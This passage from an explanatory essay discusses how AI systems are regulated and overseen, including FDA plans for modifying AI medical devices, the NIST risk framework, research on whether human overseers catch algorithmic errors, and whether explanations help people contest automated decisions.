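5. **Carry out the plan.** If the retrained model passes every test, the developer can release it without another application, but has to document the work. If it fails, the developer can't release it under the plan.

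A change outside the plan, such as using the program to find broken ribs, would generally need a new application. The FDA authorised Caption Guidance, software that helps people without specialist training capture ultrasound images of the heart, in February 2020 with a plan for future modifications. The agency's public list of AI-enabled devices passed 1,200 in 2025, but only a small minority of those devices had such a plan.

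This resolves part of the conflict between adaptation and testing, because the developer commits to a test before knowing how the new version will perform. But it works only for changes that someone foresaw. DARPA wanted SAIL-ON to produce systems that would react to the unexpected, and developers could not describe those reactions in advance. Even an update that passes every test can make what doctors have learned about the system's mistakes less reliable. The FDA's guidance expects developers to tell users about updates, which helps, but a radiologist told only that sensitivity has risen by two points would not know which cases to watch.

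American developers outside regulated fields can follow the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in January 2023. It organises the work under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. An organisation that follows it would, for example, identify the setting where a system will operate, document how the model works, monitor it in use, and have a way to switch it off. The framework lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, including "explainable and interpretable". NIST acknowledges that these characteristics can conflict, for instance when a more interpretable model is less accurate, and lets each organisation decide how to balance them.

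The framework sets no minimum standard, so a company can follow it and still deploy a system that nobody can explain. But other laws can give it legal weight. Under Texas's AI law, in force since January 2026, a company that discovers its own violation through an internal review has a defence if it substantially follows NIST's profile for generative AI or a similar framework.

### Whether people can do what oversight laws expect

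Ben Green, who studies the use of algorithms in government, surveyed 41 policies on human oversight in 2022. Some restricted decisions made without human involvement, some stressed that officials could override the algorithm, and some required human involvement to be "meaningful". Green argued that all three approaches assume people can reliably spot and correct an algorithm's mistakes, which the evidence contradicts. He concluded that oversight rules therefore do harm, because they make it seem safe for a government to use a faulty algorithm and let the agency and the developer shift blame to the official who approved the output.

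The experiments on malfunctioning AI largely support the first part of his argument. Few of the doctors and students who classified heart sounds mentioned unprompted that the AI had become less reliable, and Article 14 is meant to ensure that overseers can detect such a change. The article refers to automation bias, which suggests that lawmakers knew about the problem. But it requires only that overseers be able to remain aware of the bias, and a radiologist who is aware of it can still accept a wrong diagnosis.

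Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, adds that oversight may weaken with use. In his own research, he reports, people came to rely more on systems that gave direct answers than on systems that supported their own deliberation. When the system later gave wrong guidance, this reliance made even obvious errors harder to detect. An agency that judged such a system by its first few months might record faster decisions and miss the decline in scrutiny. Spatola gives no figures, so the size of the effect is hard to judge.

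Green would put the burden on institutions instead of individual overseers. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The agency could go ahead only after the public had reviewed this justification. Applied to Article 14, this could mean a trial in which overseers face a known number of wrong outputs and the deployer reports how many they catch. This would be much better evidence than a certificate that the overseers had attended a course. The trial would also have to continue after approval if Spatola is right.

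Green's criticism is weaker against a reviewer who examines a case because someone has complained. The applicant has already identified the disputed refusal, so the reviewer does not have to search for one mistake among a thousand routine refusals. The applicant can also supply evidence, such as a payslip, that was not available to the model or the first official.

### Explanations as a way to contest decisions

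The duty in the Dun & Bradstreet case serves this kind of review. The duty could be worthwhile even if explanations never helped a doctor or loan officer catch another error, because CK knew facts about herself that the company did not, had only one decision to study, and had a strong reason to study it. Most experiments on explanations tested people in the overseer's position, so they provide little evidence about people in hers.

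Explanations reduced people's intention to appeal in one experiment, which gives some cause for concern. In UCD Smurfit School's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, 859 British adults imagined losing a court case that a judge had decided with AI's help. Some were told how the AI worked, some were told how it had reached its recommendation, and the rest got no explanation. On a seven-point scale, explanations raised confidence that the process was reliable from 2.82 to 4.22. The intention to appeal fell from 5.26 to 4.46 with the first kind of explanation and to 4.33 with the second.

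The study presents explanations as a way for courts to strengthen trust. But a drop in the number of people who want to appeal is good only if those who lose interest mostly have a weak case. The participants had no real case and no facts of their own to set against the ruling, so the study can't show whether an explanation would also discourage someone who had been wronged. A better experiment would give some participants a decision based on a false record and count how many noticed.

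Several legal and philosophical papers from 2026 express doubt that the usual explanations help people contest decisions. According to SmarterArticles, a systematic review by Benjamin Fresz, Elena Dubovitskaya and Marco Huber found that most research meant to connect law with explainable AI fails to do so. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* argues that counterfactuals are an inefficient way to find mistakes in the data or the computation. It also notes that developers must show that a model is reliable overall, but the person affected has to find the error in her own case.

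Górski calls technical explanations a "regulatory fiction" because a company can formally comply while telling the applicant nothing she can use. He gives the example of an explanation that being 55 contributed 40 per cent towards a refusal. He compares the bank to a judge who has heard an expert witness. The judge has to justify a ruling by setting out the facts, the relevant rules and an argument that connects them. Citing the expert's conclusion isn't enough, and nobody expects a record of the judge's brain activity. Górski wants banks to add the same kind of justification to any technical explanation.

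*An Uninterpretable Right* argues that rights to explanation are reassuring but misleading because legal reasoning and machine reasoning are so different. Górski accepts this difference and proposes that the bank justify its decision in legal terms. An applicant can rebut a stated argument much more easily than a percentage. However, the bank could write a respectable justification for a refusal that the model based on something else, such as her postcode. The Court of Justice guards against this by insisting on the principles "actually applied", so the justification would have to accompany a faithful explanation, as Górski intends, and not replace it.

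Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR already gives people some claim to better evidence than counterfactuals or LIME provide. The right to express a view would let applicants submit facts that the model left out. Under a GDPR recital, companies should correct inaccurate data and minimise errors, which supports showing applicants the data held about them. A right to an explanation could include letting applicants test the model on other inputs or learn how often equally good models disagree about their case.

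The last two claims are the most disputable. Recitals guide the interpretation of EU law but do not create duties by themselves, and no ruling so far appears to require a lender to train a hundred models to see how many would approve an applicant. Freiesleben and colleagues concede that their proposals would be costly and could expose proprietary information, but argue that the right to contest a decision is nearly meaningless without such evidence. If a company can't supply it, they say, perhaps it should not automate the decision.
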